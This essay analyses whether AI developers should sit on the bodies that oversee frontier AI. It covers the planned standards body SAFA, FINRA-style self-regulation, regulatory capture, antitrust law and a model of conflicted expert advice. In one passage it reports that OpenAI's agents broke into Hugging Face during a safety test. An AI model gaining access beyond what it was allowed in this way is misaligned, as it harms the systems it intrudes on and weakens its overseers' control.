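# Should AI developers sit on the bodies that oversee frontier AI?

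## What it means for a developer to sit on an oversight body

An oversight body for frontier AI is any organisation that writes rules for frontier AI developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models), tests their models, checks compliance, imposes penalties, or advises those who do. Whether developers should hold seats on such a body became a practical question in 2026. In June, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposed a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO, which industry would fund and a federal agency would supervise. On 15 September, OpenAI said it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported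 that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by early 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays its tentative name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The companies' leaders disagree about who should have final authority. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a federal agency with the power to block releases from the day it starts work, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wants an industry-funded body under federal oversight.

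### Five tasks, seven kinds of presence

Oversight bodies do several jobs, and a seat means something different in each. When a body writes rules, a member who works for a developer helps decide what every company must do, including their own employer and its competitors. That member may also be the only one who knows that a proposed test would take six months to run.

A developer with a seat on a body that tests models might see the questions in advance and train its own model to answer them. Hassabis proposes in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that the standards body develop its first tests with the labs, but eventually write "held-out" tests that the labs have not seen. Testers also see competitors' unreleased models, so the seat could let a developer learn about a rival's work.

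Members of a body that checks compliance are closer to individual cases. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes an institution that would accredit the auditors of AI companies, inspect their work, and fine them or revoke their credentials. A developer with a vote at that institution would have a say over its own auditor. Companies can also take part in the auditing process without a seat. Google's proposal would let a company respond to an auditor's findings, with a plan to fix them, before the report becomes final.

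A seat comes closest to letting a company judge its own case when the oversight body rules on disputes. In American finance, as Thomas (2026) explains in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, a stockbroker can appeal an industry panel's decision first within the industry body, then to a government agency and then to a federal court. Nobody has to follow an adviser's recommendations, but advisers still help to set the agenda. Tech Policy Press' *Google’s AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* objects to Google's proposal on this ground, arguing that by separating frontier risks from everyday ones, the company helps to decide which harms get a special regulator.

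One body could therefore admit developers to some of its work and exclude them from the rest. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy propose roughly this arrangement. They would keep industry money out of defining "safe", use industry money and engineers to build shared testing tools, and leave the evaluations to institutions with a record of public-interest work.

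Two terms help with the forms that presence can take. An industry member is a board or committee member who works for the regulated companies or whom those companies chose. A public member has no material tie to them. From the strongest form to the weakest, a company can have:

1. A majority of votes. Member companies run the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that coordinates risk management and that Thomas would turn into a regulator.
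2. A minority of votes. Thomas would give each member firm one board seat beside independent directors. With the dozen or so firms that Thomas expects, industry would be in the minority only if the board had at least thirteen independents.
3. A non-voting seat. On 1 June 2026 the European Commission appointed a 174-member Advisory Forum, according to Jaganathan (2026), in *Daily Briefing*; the forum is open to industry and gives advice on the EU's AI Act, but does not decide cases.
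4. A place on a technical committee. The AI Act leaves technical standards to private bodies whose participants come mostly from industry, as Thomas points out.
5. Staff on loan. Thomas would have the labs lend researchers and safety staff to help write audit rules.
6. Funding. Hassabis expects most of a standards body's money to come from industry, because large-scale testing needs expensive people and a lot of computing power.
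7. A right to be consulted. Hassabis's plan to develop the first tests "in consultation with" the labs would give them this much.

That order follows formal power, which may not match actual influence. A company that can stop funding the body may have more leverage than a company with one vote in twenty-five. A compulsory fee doesn't give a company this leverage, because it can't threaten to withhold the money. Nguyen and colleagues compare developers who fund their own evaluators to the banks that paid for their own credit ratings before the 2008 crisis. They want multiyear agreements that tie funding to model access so that a company can't quietly withdraw either.

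Control over outside evaluators' access may matter most. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) observes that outside evaluation typically happens when a company opts in or pays for it, and that the company controls the terms either way. Developers already have this power without a seat on an oversight body, so removing them from one would not reduce it.

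### Industry regulators and three-sided boards

Google's FARO is a self-regulatory organization (SRO), a private body, funded by an industry, that writes and enforces rules for that industry. An SRO may have a supervising agency, a part of government that can approve, reject or replace its rules and decisions. The usual American example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Thomas describes two tracks for changing FINRA's rules. Minor changes take effect on publication, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them. Larger changes first need public comment and the SEC's approval, which often takes a few months.

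Compulsory membership matters as much as supervision. Every brokerage firm must join FINRA to trade. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that a voluntary body can bind its members, but not a company that stays out or somebody who modifies a model whose weights anyone can download. Under the reported plan, SAFA would have no supervising agency, so no public official could strike down a bad rule made by its board.

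A tripartite board has seats for three sides, usually employers, workers and either government or independent members. The theory behind a third side predates the AI debate. In *Tripartism* (online 2018), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argue that the conditions that let a regulator and a company learn to cooperate also let them collude. Standard remedies, such as rotating officials or limiting their discretion, hinder cooperation as well as collusion. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore propose giving public interest groups real power in the process. In *Responsive regulation*, Braithwaite predicts that money will capture any regulation that involves only the state and business. A critique, *Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, replies that this underrates how subtly interest groups exert influence. Presumably they could influence the third side as well.

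### Capture by interest, by information and by outlook

Regulatory capture occurs when an overseer serves the regulated industry at the public's expense. People use the term loosely, and *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) sets three tests for anyone who alleges it. The accuser should give an account of the public interest that evidence could refute, show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's, and show that the industry intended the shift and did enough to cause a good part of it. A rule that happens to suit an industry is not enough to show capture.

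Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture from weak capture. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation or with an entirely new regime. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation but leaves them positive. Their contributors, who studied mostly American agencies, found that capture was limited where it existed. So evidence that industry members had softened some rules wouldn't by itself show that a board was worse than having no board.

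The first test is the hardest to meet. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests comparing policy with statutes to see whether special interests pulled it away from what the legislature enacted. When companies set up a standards body by themselves, with no statute behind it, outsiders can't make that comparison.

Capture can come about in at least three ways, and Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, discusses all of them.

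Capture by interest is the familiar kind. Regulators may depend on industry for fees, hope for a better-paid job there, or face pressure from legislators whom the industry supports. An industry member on a board is a simpler case, because the company already pays the member, who may just vote in its favor. Limits on industry votes address this directly. A cooling-off period addresses the hope of an industry job by requiring a gap between working for the regulated industry and working for its overseer, in either direction.

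Capture by information happens when the overseer knows only what the industry tells it. It arises from the regulated company's information advantage, which is what the company knows about its product and the overseer does not. For AI, Thomas lists training data, reinforcement learning techniques, safety evaluations and capability assessments, much of it proprietary or held only in insiders' heads. Kwak cites the legal scholar Wendy Wagner on how companies can flood an agency with complex submissions that it must consider, and Nicholas Bagley on how an agency acting in good faith may lack the means to read them sceptically. Reducing the number of industry seats won't fix this, and could make it worse if the people who leave were the ones who understood the submissions. A body with its own skilled testers and guaranteed access to models would be better protected.

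Capture by outlook can happen without a bribe or a gap in knowledge. Kwak argues that before the financial crisis, banks won over federal regulators partly by convincing them that deregulation served the public. According to ProMarket's summary of the mechanism, regulators are more inclined to adopt the views of people they see as members of their own group or as having high status. Kwak concedes that this is hard to prove. The three tests are also hard to apply to it, because a shared assumption may have no clear author whose intent could be judged.

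This third kind is a difficulty for frontier AI because so much of the expertise is in the companies. A board with no industry members could still consist largely of people who trained at the same labs and expect to work with the same colleagues again. Nguyen and colleagues report a related concern about FINRA, "composition drift", in which public representatives' conflicts of interest change and move a board's focus away from public priorities, even though the number of seats stays the same.

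### The premises on each side

The case for giving developers seats starts from the claim that they have the relevant knowledge, which hardly anyone denies. The main question is whether they need a vote to contribute it. Google and Thomas both point out that an industry-funded body could pay market salaries, in which case it could hire some of the experts outright. Developers could also share what they know through weaker forms of presence. Cases where voting insiders caught an error that outside staff, or insiders with no vote, had missed would help answer the question. Evidence that insiders merely know more would support giving them a hearing, which is much less than a vote.

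A second premise is that rules written with developers are more workable. Reiss (2012), in *The Benefits of Capture*, argues that industry can help an agency with compliance and with unintended consequences, but treats when such closeness serves the public as an empirical question. Thomas makes the point against SB 813, a Californian bill that would license private verifiers of AI companies but give the companies no direct role in setting standards. Thomas expects those standards to be poorly informed and to lag behind the technology. *Empowering Stakeholders*, however, finds that joint rule-writing succeeds only when, at a minimum, the issues are local, the groups are willing to cooperate, and the mainstream can exclude the fringe. Frontier AI is far from a local issue. One could test the premise by counting how often a body has to withdraw or repair its rules, but one would also have to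 check that the rules still reduce harm, because rules can be made more workable simply by requiring less.

Another argument for including developers is that firms follow rules more readily if they helped to make them. Thomas's own opening example is awkward for this argument. Anthropic dropped a safety guarantee for new models that it had written itself, explaining that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". Thomas concludes that membership must be compulsory, so that no company loses ground by complying. That seems right, but it is an argument for binding rules regardless of who writes them. A better test would be to compare violations of equally strict rules written with and without the firms.

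The objections to seats also depend on how much influence a seat adds, because companies can influence a regulator without one. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that industry could capture a central government regulator even without corruption. Studies of AI lobbying, including *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* by Wei, Ezell and colleagues and *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* by Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), examine how that influence works. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) adds that fast innovation, unequal information and concentrated resources all make capture more likely, and AI has all three.

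A developer's seat on an oversight body might matter a good deal if members gain from lax rules. A developer that spends longer on safety releases its models later, loses customers and may lose investors. But the incentive to favor lax rules varies, because a company that already meets a strict standard would have to change little and may benefit if a rival struggles to meet it. Voting records would help show whether developers favor lax rules, and so would changes in a body's rules after its balance of seats changed.

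Incumbents may also use rules to burden rivals. *The Failure of Private Regulation* (Yue et al., 2013), a study of Manhattan banks, argues that market elites can take over a private body meant for coordination and use it for their own advantage, making it a less effective regulator. Some people in AI already fear that SAFA will shut out competitors, especially open-source developers, according to 李 in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. Thomas answers that frontier models cost billions of dollars to train, so the cost of compliance keeps nobody out. That reply is fair for a rival with billions to spend but weaker for a small team whose modified model crosses a capability threshold.

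This objection conflicts with the previous one, since one predicts lenient rules and the other strict ones. They can both be true if members favour lenient rules when they would bear the costs themselves and strict rules when others would. Researchers could test this by working out what each rule costs members and outsiders, and then seeing who enters the market. The evidence would still need careful interpretation. Carpenter and Moss criticise the economist W. Kip Viscusi for inferring, from large textile firms' lack of interest in changing a cotton-dust standard, that the firms valued it as a barrier to newcomers. Inertia or public support for the standard could also explain their lack of interest.

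The last objection is that the public will distrust the result, however good the rules are. Nguyen and colleagues expect allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to hesitate before accepting an industry-funded American body as an arbiter of international standards. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a poll in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data center construction. The poll shows support for rules, but not whether people would trust a board less because three of its fifteen members came from AI companies. A survey could test this directly by describing the same body with different boards.

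## The standards body planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

### How the government dropped out

The early proposals for an industry body gave the government final authority. In April 2026 Mark Thomas, a Harvard Law School graduate who had worked in the White House budget office, argued in the online journal Lawfare for a self-regulatory organization (SRO) under federal supervision. Google adopted the structure in a June proposal that linked to his article, and called the body a FARO. The government was improvising its oversight of AI at the time. Thomas (2026) recalls in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic disable its Fable 5 model, and that the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Both restrictions ended after informal negotiations.

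Demis Hassabis's essay of 14 July added a timetable. Developers would submit each new model up to thirty days before release, as Nguyen and colleagues explain, and the standards body would test it for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Companies would take part voluntarily at first. Once the process had been shown to work, they would have to take part to deploy a model in the United States. Three days after the essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan for a FINRA-style regulator that would report to the SEC. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop the plan.

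No such regulator followed. According to 李, who relays reporting by The Information, the White House drafted an executive order for a public-private body. The effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more. It is unclear how closely the draft order followed the Treasury plan.

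The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported on 13 September that the three companies had begun their discussions before Dario Amodei publicly called, on 12 September, for AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI's agents had added to the pressure by breaking into Hugging Face, a site where developers share open models, during a safety test. By 24 September the companies were going ahead without the government. Stan reports that FINRA is still their model. This is a little odd, since SAFA would have neither compulsory membership nor a supervising agency, the two features that mostly make FINRA a regulator.

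### What SAFA would do, and who might run it

According to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), SAFA would support outside testing before deployment, set rules for reporting incidents, and turn the labs' existing voluntary promises into specific standards of practice. It would also decide what qualifications the auditors of models and labs need, which would give the founders a say in who can audit them.

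The working group behind SAFA has not decided whether the body should also test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, already does some of this testing. 李 reports that some members of the group doubt CAISI has the resources to keep up and want to add tests of their own.

The companies have reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan about becoming the body's chief executive. Krishnan was a general partner at the venture capital firm a16z and then advised the White House on AI from January 2025 to June 2026. The reported talks came about three months after he left that role. A cooling-off rule that covered only jobs at AI developers would not apply to this move, even if the developers paid his salary.

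Others under discussion for the leadership include the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, the investor David Friedberg and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. Possible scientific advisers are Beth Barnes, who founded the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, and Paul Christiano. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and also advises CAISI, so it would be hard to classify him as an industry member or a public one. The group had not contacted everyone on the list, and some may no longer be under consideration.

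As of early December 2026, the companies do not appear to have announced a charter, chief executive or board for SAFA. An early test of the body will be whether it publishes a standard that one of its founders fails. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, which the same three companies founded with Microsoft, doubted that another organisation would help. That person thought companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry about a risk by setting up something new.

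### The Joint Commitment

The White House acted in September but created no new body. On 29 September, after a meeting with President Trump, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed a one-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the companies promise to monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, and to give oversight staff enough authority to stop models from hacking into other systems. Outside evaluators will assess the companies, and an independent board-level committee will review internal reports on the controls.

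That last promise concerns independence within a company and does not give outsiders a seat on a body that covers the whole industry. A committee of Google's directors might be a useful check on Google's managers, but it would have no authority over OpenAI and would owe its duties to Google and its shareholders.

The White House also did not announce any way to enforce the commitment. Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the matter as finished. But Amodei and Zuckerberg both called the document "a start". *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes a path toward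 self-regulation but considers other questions about governing frontier AI still open. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that reducing the risks would take legal liability and regulation.

Trump defended self-policing by saying that frontier models are so complex that outsiders would find it very hard to get into them. He was treating the developers' information advantage as a reason to leave them in charge. But the commitment relies on outside evaluators, who will need to get into the models. Somebody will also have to decide which evaluators are competent, and SAFA plans to set that kind of qualification. If it does, the companies will have helped to decide what their own promise to the president requires.

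Britain is trying a different arrangement. On 12 October the AI Security Institute, its government testing body, offered to work with developers on good practice that might later inform formal standards. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the institute says it does not want to impose requirements. It also names an American partner, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which appears to be CAISI, renamed after Trump ordered the government to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage. Developers contribute what they know but get no vote, although they also face no binding rule.

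### Who would sit, appoint, pay and overrule

The designs differ most in how much detail they give. Most of SAFA's cells in the table below are blank because its founders have not yet publicly specified those details.

| | Google (FARO) | Thomas | Nguyen and colleagues | SAFA, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sits | Independent directors and industry representatives, in unstated numbers | Independent members, outnumbering industry by two or three | Allied governments and public interest groups have reserved seats; industry's share unstated | Undecided |
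| Who appoints | Unstated | Member firms elect industry members; both groups approve each new independent | Unstated | A working group is discussing candidates for top posts |
| Who pays | Industry | Compute providers, through a levy | Non-industry sources for safety specifications; industry for shared testing tools | Not reported |
| Who can overrule | A federal agency | A federal agency, then the courts | Unstated, though a body under the SEC could be reasonable | No government agency |
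| Who must join | Developers of a frontier model | Domestic developers above a computing threshold | Unstated; contracts would secure access to models | Undecided |

Google's description of the board leaves open the balance between independent directors and company representatives. It would fit a board with twelve independents and three company representatives, or the reverse. Thomas is much more precise. The April design gave every member firm its own seat. In an important change, the July design has the firms jointly elect a smaller number of industry members, because a seat for each firm makes the board too large once the independents are added, and because a member elected by several firms has less reason to push rules that help just one of them. Founding developers might still get a seat each for a transitional period, which Thomas thinks may be politically necessary.

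Elections work less well when there are few voters. Thomas estimates that only a handful of models on the market clear the proposed threshold, so there might be only five companies voting. If each company had one vote and a simple majority filled each industry seat, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could agree on a slate and win them all. Thomas worries about voting blocs among firms that own parts of one another (Google is an investor in Anthropic) and relies on the independent majority to contain them. Reserving a seat for the smaller members would be a more direct fix.

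The procedure for choosing independent board members is the most original part of the design. A nominating committee with an independent majority proposes a candidate to the full board. The candidate then needs a majority of the industry members and a separate majority of the sitting independents. The supervising agency can veto an appointment, but its approval is not required. Because the board would start with no independents, Congress would have to name the first group in the statute or create a selection committee of industry, government, civil-society and political representatives.

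Thomas wants independents whom the companies respect, and this procedure would probably produce them. It would also let the companies block anyone they expect to be difficult, and they could do so for years without it showing in the board's votes on rules. A deadlock over appointments would hurt the independents more than the industry. On a board with FINRA's current split of twelve public members and ten industry members, two empty independent seats would produce a tie, and three would give industry a majority. Thomas does not say what should happen to an empty seat. Letting independents stay on until the board approves a successor would remove the companies' incentive to stall.

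In Thomas's design, the board, including its industry members, would approve rules and decide disputes, while technical staff would write the rules. Developers would lend employees to the drafting committees. Each would also name "safety officers", who would form a standing committee with direct access to the board, as technical experts from the electricity industry do at the American grid regulator NERC. So the expertise would mostly reach the board through people who have no vote on it. Hassabis envisages a board of leading scientists, but Thomas thinks members need judgment, political sense and a willingness to challenge companies, more like an activist investor than an eminent academic. That seems sensible, but it weakens the claim that developers need votes because of what they know. In this design, the better reason to give them votes is that companies may accept rules more readily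 from a board that includes them.

Thomas disagrees with Nguyen and colleagues mainly about funding. Thomas would put an assessment on companies that sell computing power, who would pass the cost on to all their customers. The statute would set upper and lower limits on the assessment as a share of spending on compute, so that nobody could underfund the body or let it grow without limit. No single developer would then have much financial leverage over the body, although Google sells both models and computing power and so would pay the assessment directly.

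Nguyen and colleagues would go further and keep AI companies' money entirely out of defining "safe". Labs could still fund the shared testing tools through MLCommons, an engineering group that runs AI benchmarks. One suggestion for the separate evaluations is to pair the RAND Corporation, which has done classified research for decades, with the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group. Nguyen and colleagues think this separation achieves something that choosing a board's members never has.

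They have a point, since a board's composition does not affect who designs a test or sees its results. But they do not say who would provide the neutral funding. Congress could, though Thomas considers its appropriations unstable. A charitable foundation could, but its wealth may also depend on AI, as with the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI. The strict rule also seems misdirected, because a company cannot threaten to withhold a compulsory levy. A fixed levy and separate evaluators would provide most of the benefit.

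Thomas's supervising agency could reject a rule, request one by a deadline and write its own if the response was inadequate. No existing agency has quite this combination of powers. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can order NERC to propose a standard on a topic but, according to Thomas, cannot impose consequences if the proposal is poor, while the SEC can change the rules of the bodies it supervises. Thomas wants the agency to have both powers because an SRO would otherwise have little reason to do more than write one set of rules that satisfied the statute. The reported plans for SAFA include no such supervisor, so if its founders stopped after one set of rules, only public pressure could make them continue.

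### Pay, speed and the president

The case for a private body begins with pay. Thomas puts the going rate for a good AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year, which no federal agency pays. Thomas concedes that Congress could allow an agency to hire outside the ordinary pay scale, raise its own money from industry and make rules faster than usual. But according to Thomas, Congress has never given a direct regulator all three powers, though it has repeatedly given them to self-regulatory organizations (SROs).

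This prediction about Congress is fairly convincing, but Congress has made exceptions before. It lets the SEC and the federal banking regulators pay more than the ordinary federal scale, though nowhere near $1 million. The need for high pay is a reason to employ staff privately, but it has no bearing on who should sit on the board.

Speed is harder to assess. People who already know how a model works can draft a technical rule faster than people who have to learn it first. But under Thomas's plan the supervising agency must approve each rule before it takes effect, which will use up some of the time saved. SAFA would skip that step, and it could open within months because it needs no statute. Companies could leave SAFA whenever they liked, though, so its rules might not be worth much even if it wrote them quickly. Thomas suggests a middle course until Congress acts. A provisional body could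 submit testing guidelines to CAISI for approval, and the government could then buy AI only from companies that followed them, which would give companies that wanted federal contracts a reason to stay.

Another argument for a private board is that the president cannot dismiss its members. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the firing of a Federal Trade Commission member, the Supreme Court allowed presidents to remove the heads of independent agencies at will. Thomas concludes that formal independence now does little to protect an agency, and that an SRO's nonprofit board offers stronger protection. Its members would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, also prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator under White House control.

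Thomas's board would be well protected against dismissal but less so against obstruction. A president who could not fire the board could still direct the agency above it, which in Thomas's design approves the rules, can veto new board members and must sign off on the budget. Thomas would limit the obstruction by confining the agency's edits to listed subjects, requiring it to give reasons and letting courts review disputes. A body with binding rules could not do without the agency, because the courts do not let private rules bind anyone without government approval.

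No agency would oversee SAFA, but the White House could still influence it. Officials told its founders to agree on standards among themselves, and the person they reportedly approached to run it had left the White House in June. The Fable 5 episode also showed that, even without an AI regulator, the government can force a developer to withdraw a model. A formally independent board might well consider that power before adopting a standard the president disliked.

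### Developers left outside

Thomas would make some companies follow the rules without giving them a vote. Foreign developers would have to comply to sell to American businesses, but they could not join the body, partly because their staff could not get the security clearances that some tests require. Companies that deploy open-weight models (models that anyone can download and modify) would answer directly to the supervising agency. The agency would test these models at public expense and keep a register of those that passed. Anyone who deployed one would have to declare, under penalty, that they had not weakened its safeguards.

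This may burden open-weight developers less than it seems to, since somebody else pays for the first test. They would still have no say in the body's work, while the companies that sell competing closed models would hold seats on its board. To protect open-weight developers, Thomas mainly proposes that the agency write the open-weight rules and decide which models count as frontier models. Thomas observes that this definition determines both who bears the costs and who votes, so established companies have an interest in setting it to suit themselves.

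The other designs are less careful about this. Google would start from the same threshold as Thomas, 10^26 computing operations in training, although it considers the number a crude measure of risk. Either the National Institute of Standards and Technology or the FARO would then replace it with a test of what a model can do. If the FARO did this, a board with industry members would decide who belonged to the FARO. SAFA would go further. According to 李, it would set the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation, and no agency would check them.

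SAFA's first round of evaluations would probably not cover Meta or most open-source developers, though its standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. A small developer left out of that round saves the expense of compliance in 2027 but has no part in writing rules it may face in 2029, by which time customers and insurers may treat those rules as normal practice. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that critics see the companies' safety proposals as partly a way to entrench themselves against smaller rivals, and also cites Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, one such rival.

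Nobody can confirm that suspicion before SAFA has written any rules. Once it has, the rules to look at are those that burden open-weight developers much more than closed ones, such as a ban on releasing weights above some level of capability. Such a ban could be justified, because a developer cannot recall a downloaded model, but it would also remove competitors to closed-model companies. A board made up only of those companies would struggle to persuade anyone that it had adopted the ban for safety reasons.

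Meta and Nvidia are a different case, because neither is small and both were able to stop a plan the White House was considering. Their opposition is evidence against the idea that the whole industry wants a regulator it can control. It is consistent with the idea that a regulator would favour some companies over others, but also with a simple dislike of regulation. Nvidia in particular might expect to sell fewer chips if its customers released models more slowly. Both companies signed the Joint Commitment a few weeks later, so they were evidently willing to accept audits and internal controls as long as no outside body could enforce them.

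If SAFA opens without Meta and xAI, a rule that slows down its three members will send some of their customers to those companies, and the members will know this when they vote. To address this, Thomas proposes compulsory membership, which requires a statute. SAFA could try to recruit the other large developers instead, but it might have to weaken its standards to get them.

### Competitors who agree on rules

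The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If three leading developers agree to hold back any model that fails a test, they are restraining trade in the ordinary sense, and a court would have to decide whether the restraint was reasonable.

Government involvement can exempt such an agreement from antitrust law, but only under certain conditions. The leading case on boards that regulate their own trade is *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015). The board was a state agency, and six of its eight members were practising dentists elected by other dentists. When people without dental licences began to sell cheap teeth whitening, dentists complained, and the board sent at least 47 letters telling the sellers and their suppliers to stop. The Federal Trade Commission found that this broke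 antitrust law. The board argued that it was immune because it was part of the state.

The Supreme Court ruled against the board by six votes to three. It held that when a controlling number of a board's members are active in the market it regulates, the board is immune only if the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must actually review the substance of the board's decisions, have the power to veto or change them, and not be active in the market itself. Justice Alito complained in dissent that the majority had not defined "a controlling number". That gap would matter for a board like Thomas's if it relied on this kind of immunity, because its industry members would hold a minority of the votes but could block every new independent member. Thomas avoids the problem by asking Congress for an explicit antitrust exception.

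SAFA would have no statute behind it and no government supervisor. The dental board was a state agency and was still denied immunity. Three private companies acting on their own have a weaker claim, and a "morally binding" promise to the president does not change this, because no official reviews their decisions.

Lack of immunity would not make SAFA illegal. Courts usually weigh a private standard's benefits against its harm to competition, and a test of whether a model helps people build biological weapons has an obvious benefit. Courts are more suspicious when companies with a stake in the result control the vote. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel conduit, the piping that protects electrical wires, had recruited new members to a private fire-safety association to vote plastic conduit out of its model code. The Supreme Court refused them immunity. It accepted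 that private safety standards can benefit consumers, provided that the procedure keeps members with an economic interest from biasing the result. SAFA therefore has a legal reason, as well as a political one, to give independents a majority and to have outside experts write down the grounds for each rule.

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, according to the Associated Press report *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development. The claim's weakness is that executives can hold the same opinion without having agreed on anything. A standards body would remove that weakness for a future plaintiff, because its members would have a written agreement. If its rules delayed releases,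 the plaintiff could also point to the delay.

Companies disagree about how much antitrust protection they need. Amodei has asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman of OpenAI has said that safety work need not wait for one. Each may be right about a different activity. Warning a competitor about a new kind of attack carries little antitrust risk, but agreeing on when to release a model carries a good deal. Mills reports that a bipartisan bill that Senators Banks and Schiff backed in July would create a narrow exemption for labs that share information about threats. As described, the exemption would cover such warnings but not agreements on release dates.

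Thomas proposes a wider exception for safety coordination in the statute that would create the SRO. Until then, the president could use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among companies and shield them from antitrust liability. Either route would restore the government role that SAFA's founders chose to leave out.

In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about an exemption. Most who answered opposed a formal one but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could specify which kinds of cooperation the government would not challenge, and it would take far less time than a statute. It would not stop private plaintiffs, such as the subscribers who sued in September, from taking the companies to court.

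## When an expert with a conflict of interest should advise, vote or be ignored

The designs for an AI standards body differ over how much say to give the companies that know most about the models. Economists have studied a simple version of this choice for decades, and the standard model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). In the model, an expert knows something that a decision-maker needs to know, but the expert wants a somewhat different decision. The decision-maker knows about this bias and can't check what the expert says.

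Crawford and Sobel conclude that an expert with a conflict of interest can be believed only when speaking vaguely. Suppose a developer always wants rules slightly laxer than the overseer does. If the overseer believed the developer's exact figures, the developer would report figures that were a little too low. If the overseer added a correction, the developer would expect it and go lower still. The overseer can still believe a broad statement such as "this calls for a strict rule", because a false one would lead to a very different rule, which the developer would like even less than the one it would get by telling the truth.

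### A worked example

Suppose the right strictness for a rule is a number from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. Only the developer knows this number, and the developer wants a rule 0.1 less strict than the right one. The overseer's loss is the squared distance between the rule it adopts and the right one, so doubling the error quadruples the loss.

An overseer who ignores the developer does best to pick 0.5. Its average loss is then 1/12, or about 0.083.

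If the overseer asks for advice, the developer can credibly say only "below 0.7" or "above 0.7". The overseer responds with the middle of the range, 0.35 or 0.85. When the right strictness is exactly 0.7, the developer wants 0.6, which is equally far from both rules, so it has no reason to lie. A dividing line at 0.5 would fail because the overseer would choose between 0.25 and 0.75, and a developer who knew that the right answer was 0.55 would want 0.45 and falsely say "below". *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) gives the general formula for these dividing lines, which allows only one when the bias is 0.1. The average loss with advice is about 0.031.

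If the overseer lets the developer decide, every rule is 0.1 too lax and the loss is 0.1 squared, or 0.010, about a third of the loss when the developer only advises. The overseer accepts a small, constant error in exchange for a decision that uses everything the developer knows.

With a bias of 0.4, the ranking of the options changes. Advice carries no information once the bias reaches 0.25, so asking for it is no better than ignoring the developer. Handing over the decision gives a loss of 0.16, nearly twice the loss from ignoring the developer. These two losses are equal when the squared bias is 1/12, at a bias of about 0.29.

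The comparison of advice with delegation comes from Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002). Dessein shows that, in general, a decision-maker should prefer delegation unless the conflict of interest is too large relative to the decision-maker's own uncertainty. An overseer can therefore weaken the case for delegation by learning more. If its own testers could narrow the right answer to a range 0.3 wide, it could pick the middle and lose only 0.0075, less than it would lose by letting the developer decide.

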